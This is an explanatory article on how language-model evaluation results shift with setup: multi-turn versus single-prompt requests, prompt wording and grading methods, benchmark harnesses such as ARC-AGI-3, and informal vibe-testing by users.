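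| Task | Original | Bullet points | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. (The paper also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be a relative drop of 28%, but the 39% matches its full results.) With the bullet points, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were no better than the others at avoiding the drop.

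### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times, so they could also compare a model's good runs with its bad ones. They call the 90th percentile of the ten scores "aptitude" and the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles "unreliability". These are the averages over the 15 models.

| | Original instruction | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Good run (90th percentile) | 76.2 | 64.5 |
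| Bad run (10th percentile) | 52.7 | 14.6 |
| Difference | 23.5 | 49.9 |

Aptitude fell by about 15% in conversation, while unreliability more than doubled. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly lose reliability rather than ability.

The method of measurement favors that conclusion. On a task with right and wrong answers, a model that succeeds in only two of ten runs still scores 100 for aptitude. If its success rate on an instruction falls from ten out of ten to six out of ten, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. A general fall in success rates will therefore show up mostly as unreliability. Still, the result shows that most failures were on instructions the model could solve on another try. If conversation had made some instructions impossible and had not affected the rest, aptitude would have fallen as much as the average score.

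Lowering the temperature did not make GPT-4o reliable over several turns. Setting it to 0 cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the model received the original instructions all at once. With one piece per turn, unreliability was still 29.7, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Commercial models can give different replies to the same prompt at temperature 0, and a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

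### An early guess that stays in the conversation

In one of the math problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight melt every hour, so his supply grows by 12 an hour and he needs 60/12 = 5 hours.

Laban and colleagues split this request into five pieces. The simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four pieces are that the fight is with his sister, he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes.

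Suppose the melting comes last. A model that answers before then will divide 60 by 20 and say 3 hours, which is reasonable given what it knows. When it learns about the melting, it should start again with 12 an hour. But its answer of 3 hours is now in the prompt, and it may try to repair that instead. In 3 hours, 24 snowballs melt, and making 24 more takes 1.2 hours, so the new answer is 4.2 hours. This is wrong because more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours. Each further repair would add 40% of the previous one, so the model would reach the right answer only if it continued forever:

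$$3\,(1+0.4+0.4^2+\dots)=\frac{3}{1-0.4}=5$$

The replies in this example are invented, but the records show signs of the same process. When models wrote several programs or database queries in one conversation, each tended to be longer than the last, as if the models were adding to old work instead of replacing it. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction.

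Models also scored lower when they answered early. On the programming and math tasks, they averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This correlation doesn't show that answering early lowers scores, because the problems that invite early guesses may also be harder to solve.

Gwern had noticed a version of this in GPT-3. Hofstadter seemed to have asked all his nonsense questions in one session, so the first absurd answer made further absurd answers more likely. Gwern added that a sensible objection likewise makes later objections more likely. This differs from the snowball problem, in which the model reuses the content of its earlier answer. An answer about the Golden Gate Bridge has no bearing on what fried eggs eat for breakfast, but it does indicate what kind of character is answering.

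### Replacing the model's earlier replies

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own replies cause the drop. They took finished conversations from the same benchmark, kept the user's messages, and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged." The model then wrote its last reply again.

On the tasks with right and wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, so the success rate rose from 69% to 75%. The first figure overstates the benefit, because some of the failures would also have succeeded on a plain rerun. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their strongest single-reply changes, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

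Removing the models' replies raised the average score over all six tasks by 2.7 points. The five models had lost between 13.7 and 22.4 points when they got the information in pieces, so this recovered only about a seventh of the loss. Scores rose by 22 points for tool commands but fell by 13 for programs, presumably because a draft of a program is often worth keeping.

The length of the replies was not the problem. In a smaller comparison, replacing each reply with a single "Acknowledged" helped by 6.9 points, and repeating the word to the original length helped by 6.8.

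*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in records of real conversations. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model wrongly carried over a setting from its UMAP code, but wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out of the prompt. Another model, acting as judge, found this kind of contamination in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14%).

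For the three most common types, Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with random, unrelated Wikipedia text of the same length, and every case disappeared. This was almost certain to happen, because the new text did not contain the mistake that the model had repeated. Li and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that length is not the cause, because they measured whether the final answer was right.

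### Newer models

The drop persists in newer models, but its size depends on the experimental setup, even for the same model. Among the models Li and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, at 13.7 points. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points in their tests, which used temperature 0 and graded only the final answer, but 28 points on the same six tasks in Laban and colleagues' results.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a much larger drop. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 91.1% to 48.5% when the request was split over several turns. (The paper prints 92.7% for the first figure, but its four scores average 91.1%.) The pieces of each request were in a logical order, so a confusing order can't explain the drop.

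Liu and colleagues blame the interaction more than the model. In their view, guessing what a typical user wants is a sensible response to an incomplete request, because training rewards models for being helpful. The simulated user contributes to the problem because it rarely objects when the model makes a wrong assumption. They also argue that bigger models or better training alone cannot solve the problem, because the user's messages lack the necessary information.

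But the user has revealed everything by the end of these conversations, as Liu and colleagues' remedy demonstrates. They had a model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%. The rewriting model had guidelines based on a few earlier examples, but it got the facts of each problem from the conversation.

Training also seems to help. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models learned to hold off on answering while information was missing, and then to answer as they would have answered a complete request. This closed much of the gap in five fairly small models.

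### Real users

People don't talk like the simulated user, and the differences could make the drop smaller or larger. A real user would probably object if the model assumed that Jay needs 100 snowballs, and the objection would prevent some failures. But someone who needs help with the problem might not notice that 4.2 hours is wrong.

Laban and colleagues think their simulation underestimates the problem because real users also leave things out. In an experiment they cite, people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. Models also imitate users unconvincingly. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that even GPT-5.6 Sol wrote unusually polished and exhaustive messages when playing the user. Only 10% of its conversations passed as human with at least one of three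 automatic detectors.

Users can also change their minds, which the original simulation leaves out. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the simulated user adds new requirements and revises earlier ones, and models lost up to about 30% of their accuracy. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 did worse as the changes became more complex.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) replaces the simulated user with follow-up questions that real patients had asked. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 for the first question to 59.0 for the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The models may have scored lower only because the follow-ups were harder. Testing this would require giving the models each follow-up as a complete question in a new conversation.

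Huang and colleagues found that 36% of later user messages in real conversations could be answered without the earlier turns. Laban and colleagues tested a task that also depends little on earlier turns, in which the user supplied a German text for translation two sentences at a time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they got the whole text at once. The drop therefore seems to depend less on the number of turns than on whether new information changes the answer to an earlier question.

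### Starting again with a clean prompt

If a model's earlier guesses make its later answers worse, a user might hope to fix the problem by restating the whole request. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong.

| How the model got the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| Bullet points in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
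| One piece per turn | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| Earlier pieces repeated every turn | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| Everything restated at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |

Restating all the requirements helps, but less than starting a new conversation would. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of conversations when it received the request one piece per turn. After a final message with the full list of requirements and a statement that its earlier answers were wrong, it succeeded in 43% of those failed conversations, or 17.5% of all conversations.

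We can estimate how the same list would have worked in a new conversation. GPT-4o failed on only 9.1% of the bullet-point prompts. Even if all of those failures fell on the instructions that had also gone wrong in conversation, it would have solved

$$\frac{40.9-9.1}{40.9}=78\%$$

of them from a clean start. The old conversation therefore did considerable harm, even with the complete request right below it.

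Starting a new conversation with one complete request removes the bad answers, which stay in place if the user only repeats the requirements. It also puts the requirements in one message, whereas removing the model's replies leaves them scattered over several. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and pasting the result into a new chat. Warning the model helps much less. When they added a line to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not provide everything at once, its score rose by only about one point.

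The summary has to leave out the model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 54.7%, while their rewritten request raised it to 73.9%. Their rewriting guidelines included taking numbers and other details only from the user. Including "the current estimate is 4.2 hours" in Jay's summary would bring the error into the new conversation.

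### Choosing what goes into the context

Developers face the same choice on a larger scale when they build agents, programs in which a model uses tools to work through a long task. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) uses the term "context engineering" for deciding which tokens to give the model at each step. The aim is to find the smallest set of useful tokens that makes the desired result likely.

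This also addresses context rot, in which models get worse at finding information as the context grows, even when it contains no mistakes. Anthropic attributes this partly to the way models compare each token with every other. A text of 1,000 tokens has about a million such pairs, and one of 10,000 tokens has about 100 million. Models are also trained on fewer long texts than short ones. Anthropic gives no figures for how much each factor contributes.

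The position of the information also matters. According to *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), performance in earlier document retrieval experiments fell by up to 30% when the relevant text was in the middle of the context. Laban and colleagues saw a milder effect in their summary task, where the user added new documents at each turn. After eight turns, 20% of the citations referred to documents from the last turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from turns two and three.

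Context rot probably explains little of the drop on their other tasks, since most of those conversations were under 8,000 tokens. But an agent that works for hours can easily fill its context window, so Anthropic recommends several ways to keep the context small:

- **Compaction:** the model summarizes the conversation and continues from the summary. AI Dungeon, by contrast, simply dropped the oldest text.
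- **Clearing tool results:** the software deletes the raw output of old searches and commands.
- **Notes:** the model writes down its progress in a file and reads it again later.
- **Retrieval when needed:** the model keeps a list of file names or links and opens a document only when it needs it.
- **Sub-agents:** other copies of the model do the detailed searching and return summaries of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

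Each of these can also remove something important. Anthropic warns that the value of a detail may become clear only after a summary has left it out, and Li and colleagues' results on programming show that old replies can be useful. Huang and colleagues tried a compromise. They kept all the user's messages but shortened each of the model's replies to one sentence, and a judging model often rated the resulting answers as good as or better than those written with the full history.

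### Two testers, two conditions

GPT-4.1 gets a database request right 93% of the time when the user writes it out in full, but only 46% of the time when the user builds up the same request over several turns. Two people who prompt it in these different ways could easily disagree about whether it can write database queries, even though both describe it accurately. The complete request gives a better idea of what the model can do, and the chat may be closer to how many people use it.

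People can also overestimate how much evidence a conversation provides. Suppose a model goes wrong at the start of 30% of conversations and then answers all ten questions badly, while in the other 70% it answers all ten well. If two people each hold one conversation, there is a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) that one will report ten failures and the other ten successes. Each person's ten answers amount to only one independent observation. Real conversations are less extreme, but the same caution applies to Hofstadter's nine questions if he asked them in one session.

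## Whether wording still matters for recent models

Two prompts can also give a model the same information in the same order and differ only in phrasing or layout. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change between such prompts. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the separators, spacing and capital letters in their prompts and found that accuracy could shift substantially. Later studies disagree about how much of this sensitivity comes from the models and how much from the way testers grade them.

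### One hundred answers to each question

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% of them right. Testers often ask each question once, but Meincke and colleagues asked each one 100 times with every prompt because a model's answers can vary even at temperature 0.

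They compared four prompts:

- The standard prompt asked for the correct answer and ended with an instruction to write "The correct answer is" followed by the answer.
- The unformatted prompt left out that instruction.
- The polite prompt began with "Please answer the following question."
- The commanding prompt began with "I order you to answer the following question."

A tester who asks a model the same question 100 times has to decide how many answers must be right for the model to pass. Meincke and colleagues used three standards: all 100, at least 90, and at least 51. They also describe two looser standards from computer science. One requires just one right answer. The other requires the right answer to be the most common, which can happen with as few as 26 right answers when there are four options.

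In this invented example, a model answers four questions 100 times each, and its wrong answers to question D are spread evenly over the other three options.

| Question | Right answers | All 100 | At least 90 | At least 51 | Most common | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | 94 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C | 62 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
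| D | 30 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **Score** | | **25%** | **50%** | **75%** | **100%** | **100%** |

One tester could report a score of 25% and another 100% from the same 400 answers. Someone who asks question C once has a 62% chance of getting the right answer, while asking many times and taking the majority answer will nearly always give the right one. A company that can't tolerate any mistakes can't use the model for this question.

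GPT-4o's results depended more on the standard for passing than on the prompt. The shares of questions passed are approximate because they come from the published differences from a 25% baseline.

| Prompt | All 100 | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| Unformatted | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| Polite | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| Commanding | 22% | 33% | 49% |

GPT-4o's 30% under the strictest standard is a better result than Meincke and colleagues' comparison with random guessing suggests. They put a random guesser's score at 25% and point out that neither model did significantly better. But 25% is the score of someone who picks one letter at random for each question and repeats it 100 times. Someone who guesses afresh each time would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting even 51 of the 100 answers to a question right.

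### Losing a perfect record

Leaving out the format instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by about 9 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 12 under the strictest standard. Under the majority standard, neither model's score changed significantly. Formatting is therefore consistently important only for someone who needs nearly every answer to be right, though Meincke and colleagues conclude that it is consistently important in general.

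The strictest standard turns very small differences in accuracy into large differences in the chance of passing. If the runs are independent, a model that is right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance of a perfect record, while one that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance. Both would almost certainly pass the majority standard. A change in the prompt that spoils one answer in a hundred can therefore turn a likely pass into a likely fail. The score is the same whether the model chose the wrong option or wrote the right one in a form that the grading software misread.

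The polite and commanding prompts scored nearly the same as the unformatted one under the strictest standard, probably because they also lacked the format instruction. If so, comparing either with the standard prompt would mix the effects of tone and format, so a fair test of tone compares them with each other.

### "Please" and "I order you"

On one question, GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points between the polite and commanding prompts. On another, it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. At least 20 questions had differences of 22 points or more, ten in each direction.

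Chance would produce a few significant differences among 198 questions, but not gaps of 60 points between two sets of 100 runs. Still, the runs may not have been fully independent. If the polite runs took place on one day and the commanding runs on another, a change in OpenAI's software could look like an effect of tone. Running the same prompt in two separate batches would have measured how much results differ between batches, but Meincke and colleagues don't report doing so.

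The differences mostly cancelled out over the whole test. Under the majority standard, GPT-4o did slightly better with the commanding prompt, but that difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini did better with the polite prompt, passing about 43% of the questions compared with 37% for the commanding one. This was the only significant difference among the six comparisons of tone. The results don't support a general rule that people should be either polite or stern with a model.

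A person with only one question can still be unlucky with the wording, but can't know in advance which wording will work better. Marcus and Davis raised this objection to rewording GPT-3's prompts. A tester who sees all the results can choose the better prompt for each question and report a higher score than either prompt achieved, but that score would be little help to anyone with a new question.

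### Wording that confuses the grader

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that most prompt sensitivity comes from poor grading. In one example they mention, changing the labels on the answer options from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

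Log-likelihood scoring is a common way to grade multiple-choice questions. The software compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer option as the next piece of text and counts the most probable option as the model's answer, without letting the model write a reply. This works well if the model was about to name an option, but not if it was about to write a sentence.

Suppose the question is which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and option B, carbon dioxide, is correct. One template ends with "Reply with one letter" and another with "Which option is right?" The table shows invented probabilities for the first token.

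| First token | "Reply with one letter" | "Which option is right?" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5% | 95% |
| A | 1% | 2% |
| B | 97% | 0.8% |
| C | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| D | 0.5% | 0.1% |

With the second template, the model would most likely write "The right option is B." But the software compares only the probabilities of the four letters and chooses A, which scores higher partly because "A" is also a common first word of a sentence. The software therefore marks the model wrong with the second template, even though the model would have given the right answer with both.

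Something like this probably happened to Gemma-2, a small model from Google. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Choosing the same letter every time on a four-option test would score about 25%. When Hua and colleagues instead let the model write its answers and had another language model judge whether they matched the correct ones, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

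Rigid answer matching causes a similar problem with open questions. For NarrativeQA, a test about stories, the usual score measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. If P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "his brother", the reply "His brother" scores 1. The reply "I think it was his brother" has P = 2/6 and R = 1, so it scores 0.5. A template that encourages full sentences will therefore lower a model's score even when its answers are correct. The effect of grading was more extreme for the Qwen model that scored 3% or 87% on math problems, depending on whether the grader looked for four hash signs.

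Software can also grade answers well without a language model. For a test called MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal. The results were about as stable across templates as those from the judging model.

### What better grading left

Relying on one language model to grade others could hide mistakes, so Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 templates. The human grades closely matched the judging model's. The two middle columns of the table give the average correlation between the rankings of the models under different templates, where 1 means that the ranking never changed. The last column gives the share of questions that the model got either right with every template or wrong with every template.

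| Benchmark | Ranking, older grading | Ranking, judging model | Same verdict with all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | Not available | 0.81 | 88% |

(For the first three benchmarks, both rankings cover only the four open models.)

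Better grading made the rankings much more stable, except on MATH, where they were already stable. On GPQA Diamond, however, the correlation was still only 0.50 among the open models. These questions are very hard for small models, so their scores may be close enough for a few lucky answers to change the rankings.

Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. This is true on average, but changing the template changed whether the answer was correct for 27% of questions across all six benchmarks, and for nearly half the questions on GPQA Diamond.

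Both findings can be true because the changes cancel out. Suppose that a share f of the n questions in a test is so uncertain that the model has a 50% chance of answering each of them correctly with any given template, while the answers to the rest never change. The standard deviation of the total score is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{4n}}$$

With f = 27% and n = 198, the variation is 1.8 percentage points, and with 1,000 questions it falls to 0.8. A developer comparing models on a large test could reasonably ignore this, but a person who asks one of the uncertain questions could get a right or a wrong answer depending on an unimportant choice of words.

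Requiring 12 identical verdicts is strict, though. If each answer had a 2.6% chance of being wrong, only about 73% of the questions would be answered correctly all 12 times. Much of the remaining sensitivity may therefore be occasional mistakes.

### The same patient in different words

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, June 2026) concludes that even minor changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice. The study used reworded questions from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical questions. The models usually coped with synonyms but often failed when the structure of a sentence changed.

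In one example, the prompt described a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. It asked for the most likely diagnosis in JSON, a data format for software, under the headings "answer" and "explanation". The model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. With different words in the prompt, it made the same diagnosis but wrote "My answer is" instead of "answer". With a different sentence structure, it chose pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs).

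A doctor would accept the reply with the wrong heading, and so would the judging model that Hua and colleagues used, but hospital software that searches for "answer" would find nothing. So whether this counts as a grading artifact depends on who or what will read the reply. The change to pulmonary edema is a real error under any kind of grading.

The example doesn't include the reworded prompts, so readers can't check whether they meant the same thing as the originals. Alkaeed's method automatically replaced medical terms with ones that a program rated as similar. Replacing "fever" with "pyrexia" preserves the meaning, but another of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument). If a prompt contains a mistake like that, a different answer may be partly due to the change in meaning.

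The study is also weak evidence about recent models. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models. Two of the medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, are of an older type that mainly classifies text and wasn't designed for conversation. The most dangerous outputs, such as incorrect doses, came from prompts designed to mislead the model rather than innocent changes of wording.

Earlier research reviewed by Alkaeed shows that some changes to a prompt affect performance more than others. GPT-4's score on clinical questions held up when researchers misspelled a few characters. In another test, changing the order of the answer options lowered its score by about 2.8%. When researchers added distracting sentences, the performance of two small models fell by 20% and 38%, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more stable. However, a distracting sentence gives the model something new to take into account,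 so it changes more than the wording.

### When to worry about the wording

For instruction-tuned models like those Hua and colleagues tested, paraphrasing a question usually has little effect on the average score, as long as the grading is good. Paraphrasing can matter much more for a single question, especially one near the limit of the model's ability. Answers to nearly half the GPQA questions were marked right under some wordings and wrong under others, compared with 14% for the easier questions from ARC-Challenge. Someone with a hard and important question could ask it in several wordings and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

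The exact wording of a format instruction still matters when software reads the reply. It also matters for log-likelihood scoring, even if the model's written answers would stay the same.

Many changes that people call wording changes also change the task. The examples in a prompt can show a model which answers are possible, and a persona prompt can tell it to make spelling mistakes. A warning about nonsense questions makes the model more likely to object. None of these changes is a paraphrase, so the stability that Hua and colleagues found across paraphrases doesn't apply to them.

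Like Meincke and colleagues, they tested models from 2024 and early 2025 that did not reason at length before answering. The newest models may be less sensitive to a paraphrase, but some still need careful instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wants. He considers it highly useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence. This is one writer's judgment, based partly on other users' reactions, but it suggests that stating a request clearly can still make a large difference.

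### One model at 70% and 100%

A tester can change a model's score without rewording the instructions, by changing what else is in the prompt. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3 (unrelated to ARC-Challenge), a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human players.

*Results*, a table from ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on November 17, 2026, but doesn't name the setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this score with software adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% in the standard setup.

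ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on an earlier version of the model, describes both setups. The standard setup gives all models the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes long conversations.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which covers an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, the score on the public games rose from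 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI benefits from a higher score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. But when ARC Prize itself tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both setups, the difference was even larger. It now publishes both results. The table gives them for each amount of reasoning the model could use.

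| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affects how well GPT-6 Astra plays these games in the adapted setup, although the standard results alone would suggest that it needs a lot. In the standard setup, the model also did worse with low reasoning effort than with none, possibly because it wrote less in its notes when it reasoned privately, and then lost that reasoning after each move.

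In a game with fixed rules, a model's earlier reasoning contains discoveries that remain true, and the model has to make them again if that reasoning is deleted. The experiments with requests split over several turns were different. The model's earlier replies contained guesses it had made before it had all the information, and those replies often made its later answers worse.

The setup also affects which model ranks first. The standard scores below are from Faisal, and the adapted scores are from ARC Prize's table. This comparison assumes that the table's figure for Claude Fable 5.2, like the other two, comes from a setup adapted to the model.

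| Model | Adapted setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI's model leads in the adapted setup and Anthropic's in the standard one. The adapted scores are so close to the maximum that it is hard to tell from them which model is best. The standard scores are further apart, but they partly measure how well each model takes notes for itself. The adapted scores are more relevant to a customer who uses the developer's own software, since that software would normally keep the reasoning.

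Readers can also easily make the mistake of comparing an old model in one setup with a new model in the other. ARC Prize's table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, but the lower score comes from the standard setup and the higher one from the adapted setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for using the higher figure to declare the start of an era of artificial general intelligence. In the standard setup, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, and the adapted software can't account for that gain.

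## How people test and rate models informally

Most people who judge a language model type in a few requests of their own and form an impression, without ever running a benchmark. This practice is known as vibe-testing. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched ten people with no experience writing prompts try to improve a GPT-3 chatbot that was supposed to guide a user through a recipe. The participants could change its prompt as often as they liked.

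They mostly changed the wording, tried one conversation and moved on. If the chatbot did what they wanted, they considered the problem solved. If it didn't, they often concluded that GPT-3 couldn't do that kind of thing. The software could replay saved conversations with a new prompt, but they preferred to improvise.

A single conversation is very weak evidence. Suppose the old prompt works in 50% of conversations and the new one in 60%. Someone who tries each prompt once will see no difference half the time. The new prompt will look better 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and worse 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), so two in five visible differences will favor the worse prompt. Reliably detecting an improvement of this size takes nearly 400 conversations with each prompt.

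The participants also instructed GPT-3 as they would a person. They explained what they wanted, often with a "please", and expected one clear instruction to be enough. They were reluctant to add examples of good replies, although with GPT-3 examples often worked better than a description.

### What experienced users look for

People who know models well also test them on a few problems of their own. In *its just a model*, a developer tried GPT-6 Astra on a couple of problems from current work. Astra handled them well, and the developer mostly attributed its failures to missing context rather than a lack of ability. The developer also acknowledges that such a trial makes it hard to compare Astra with Claude Fable 5.1.

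Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied this practice using two sources, the first of which was a survey of 51 volunteers from social media. Nearly all were technical, and 92% used AI daily. Among all respondents, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had found one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging replies, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the reply fitted their workflow. Because the respondents were people who answer posts about AI, the survey can't show how common vibe-testing is among ordinary users.

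The second source was a collection of 40 public comparisons of models, from blogs, forums, news articles and YouTube reviews. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to extract individual tests from these, then checked the results by hand. (They had chosen these two models by vibe-testing.)

They used both sources to list the ways in which testers differ. The input dimensions describe what someone asks: the type of task and its difficulty, the real-world context, the audience or persona, how much the prompt leaves open, how strict its constraints are, and whether it includes reference material. The output dimensions describe how someone judges the reply, and include correctness, clarity, tone, mental effort, reliability, and whether the user feels in control.

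One of the collected tests is a prompt to explain an idea to a non-technical reader using cooking analogies. Another tester could make it stricter by requiring exactly three analogies, or more open by not mentioning the reader. Two people could also send the same prompt and choose different winners because one wants a methodical explanation and the other a short one.

### The same answers, judged by four users

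Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether these differences can change which model wins. They invented four users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each had a description and a set of weights for the output dimensions. They used language models to rewrite 100 programming problems from each of two benchmarks as each user might have asked them. As a control, they paraphrased the problems without adding anything about the user.

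Language models then compared the answers from each user's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise the winner depended on the user's weights. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from OpenAI, on one of the benchmarks. Both models were also among the three judges, and GPT-5.1 had helped rewrite the prompts, so they may have favored their own style.

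| User | Original prompt | Neutral paraphrase | Personalized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

In the first column, the prompts are the same for all four users, so the difference between 3% and 91% comes from the criteria. The researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to be concise and go straight to the solution, while the beginner preferred GPT-OSS-20B, which wrote at length, like a tutor.

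Personalized prompts reversed the result for the beginner and the intermediate learner. Presumably GPT-5.1 could also explain things patiently, but did so only when the prompt called for it. The paraphrases hardly changed the results, which fits the finding that rewording alone usually has little effect on average scores.

The size of the effect depended on which models were compared. For the beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate against the older GPT-4o rose from 9% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's against the small Gemma 3 4B rose from 48% to 93%. The win rate between two sizes of Qwen3 stayed at 54%. The two Qwen models may have adapted to the beginner about equally well.

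Real users would probably disagree in less consistent ways than the judging models. A model told to value explanations can apply that preference to every pair, whereas a person gets tired or sometimes wants only the code. Six graduate students checked a small sample and agreed with the judging models 89% of the time on the original prompts. They made only eight comparisons on the personalized prompts, and agreement was low, so the third column of results is less certain than the first. The personalized prompts were also longer and contained more constraints, and the main experiment can't show which of these changes mattered.

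### When a team can't tell what to fix

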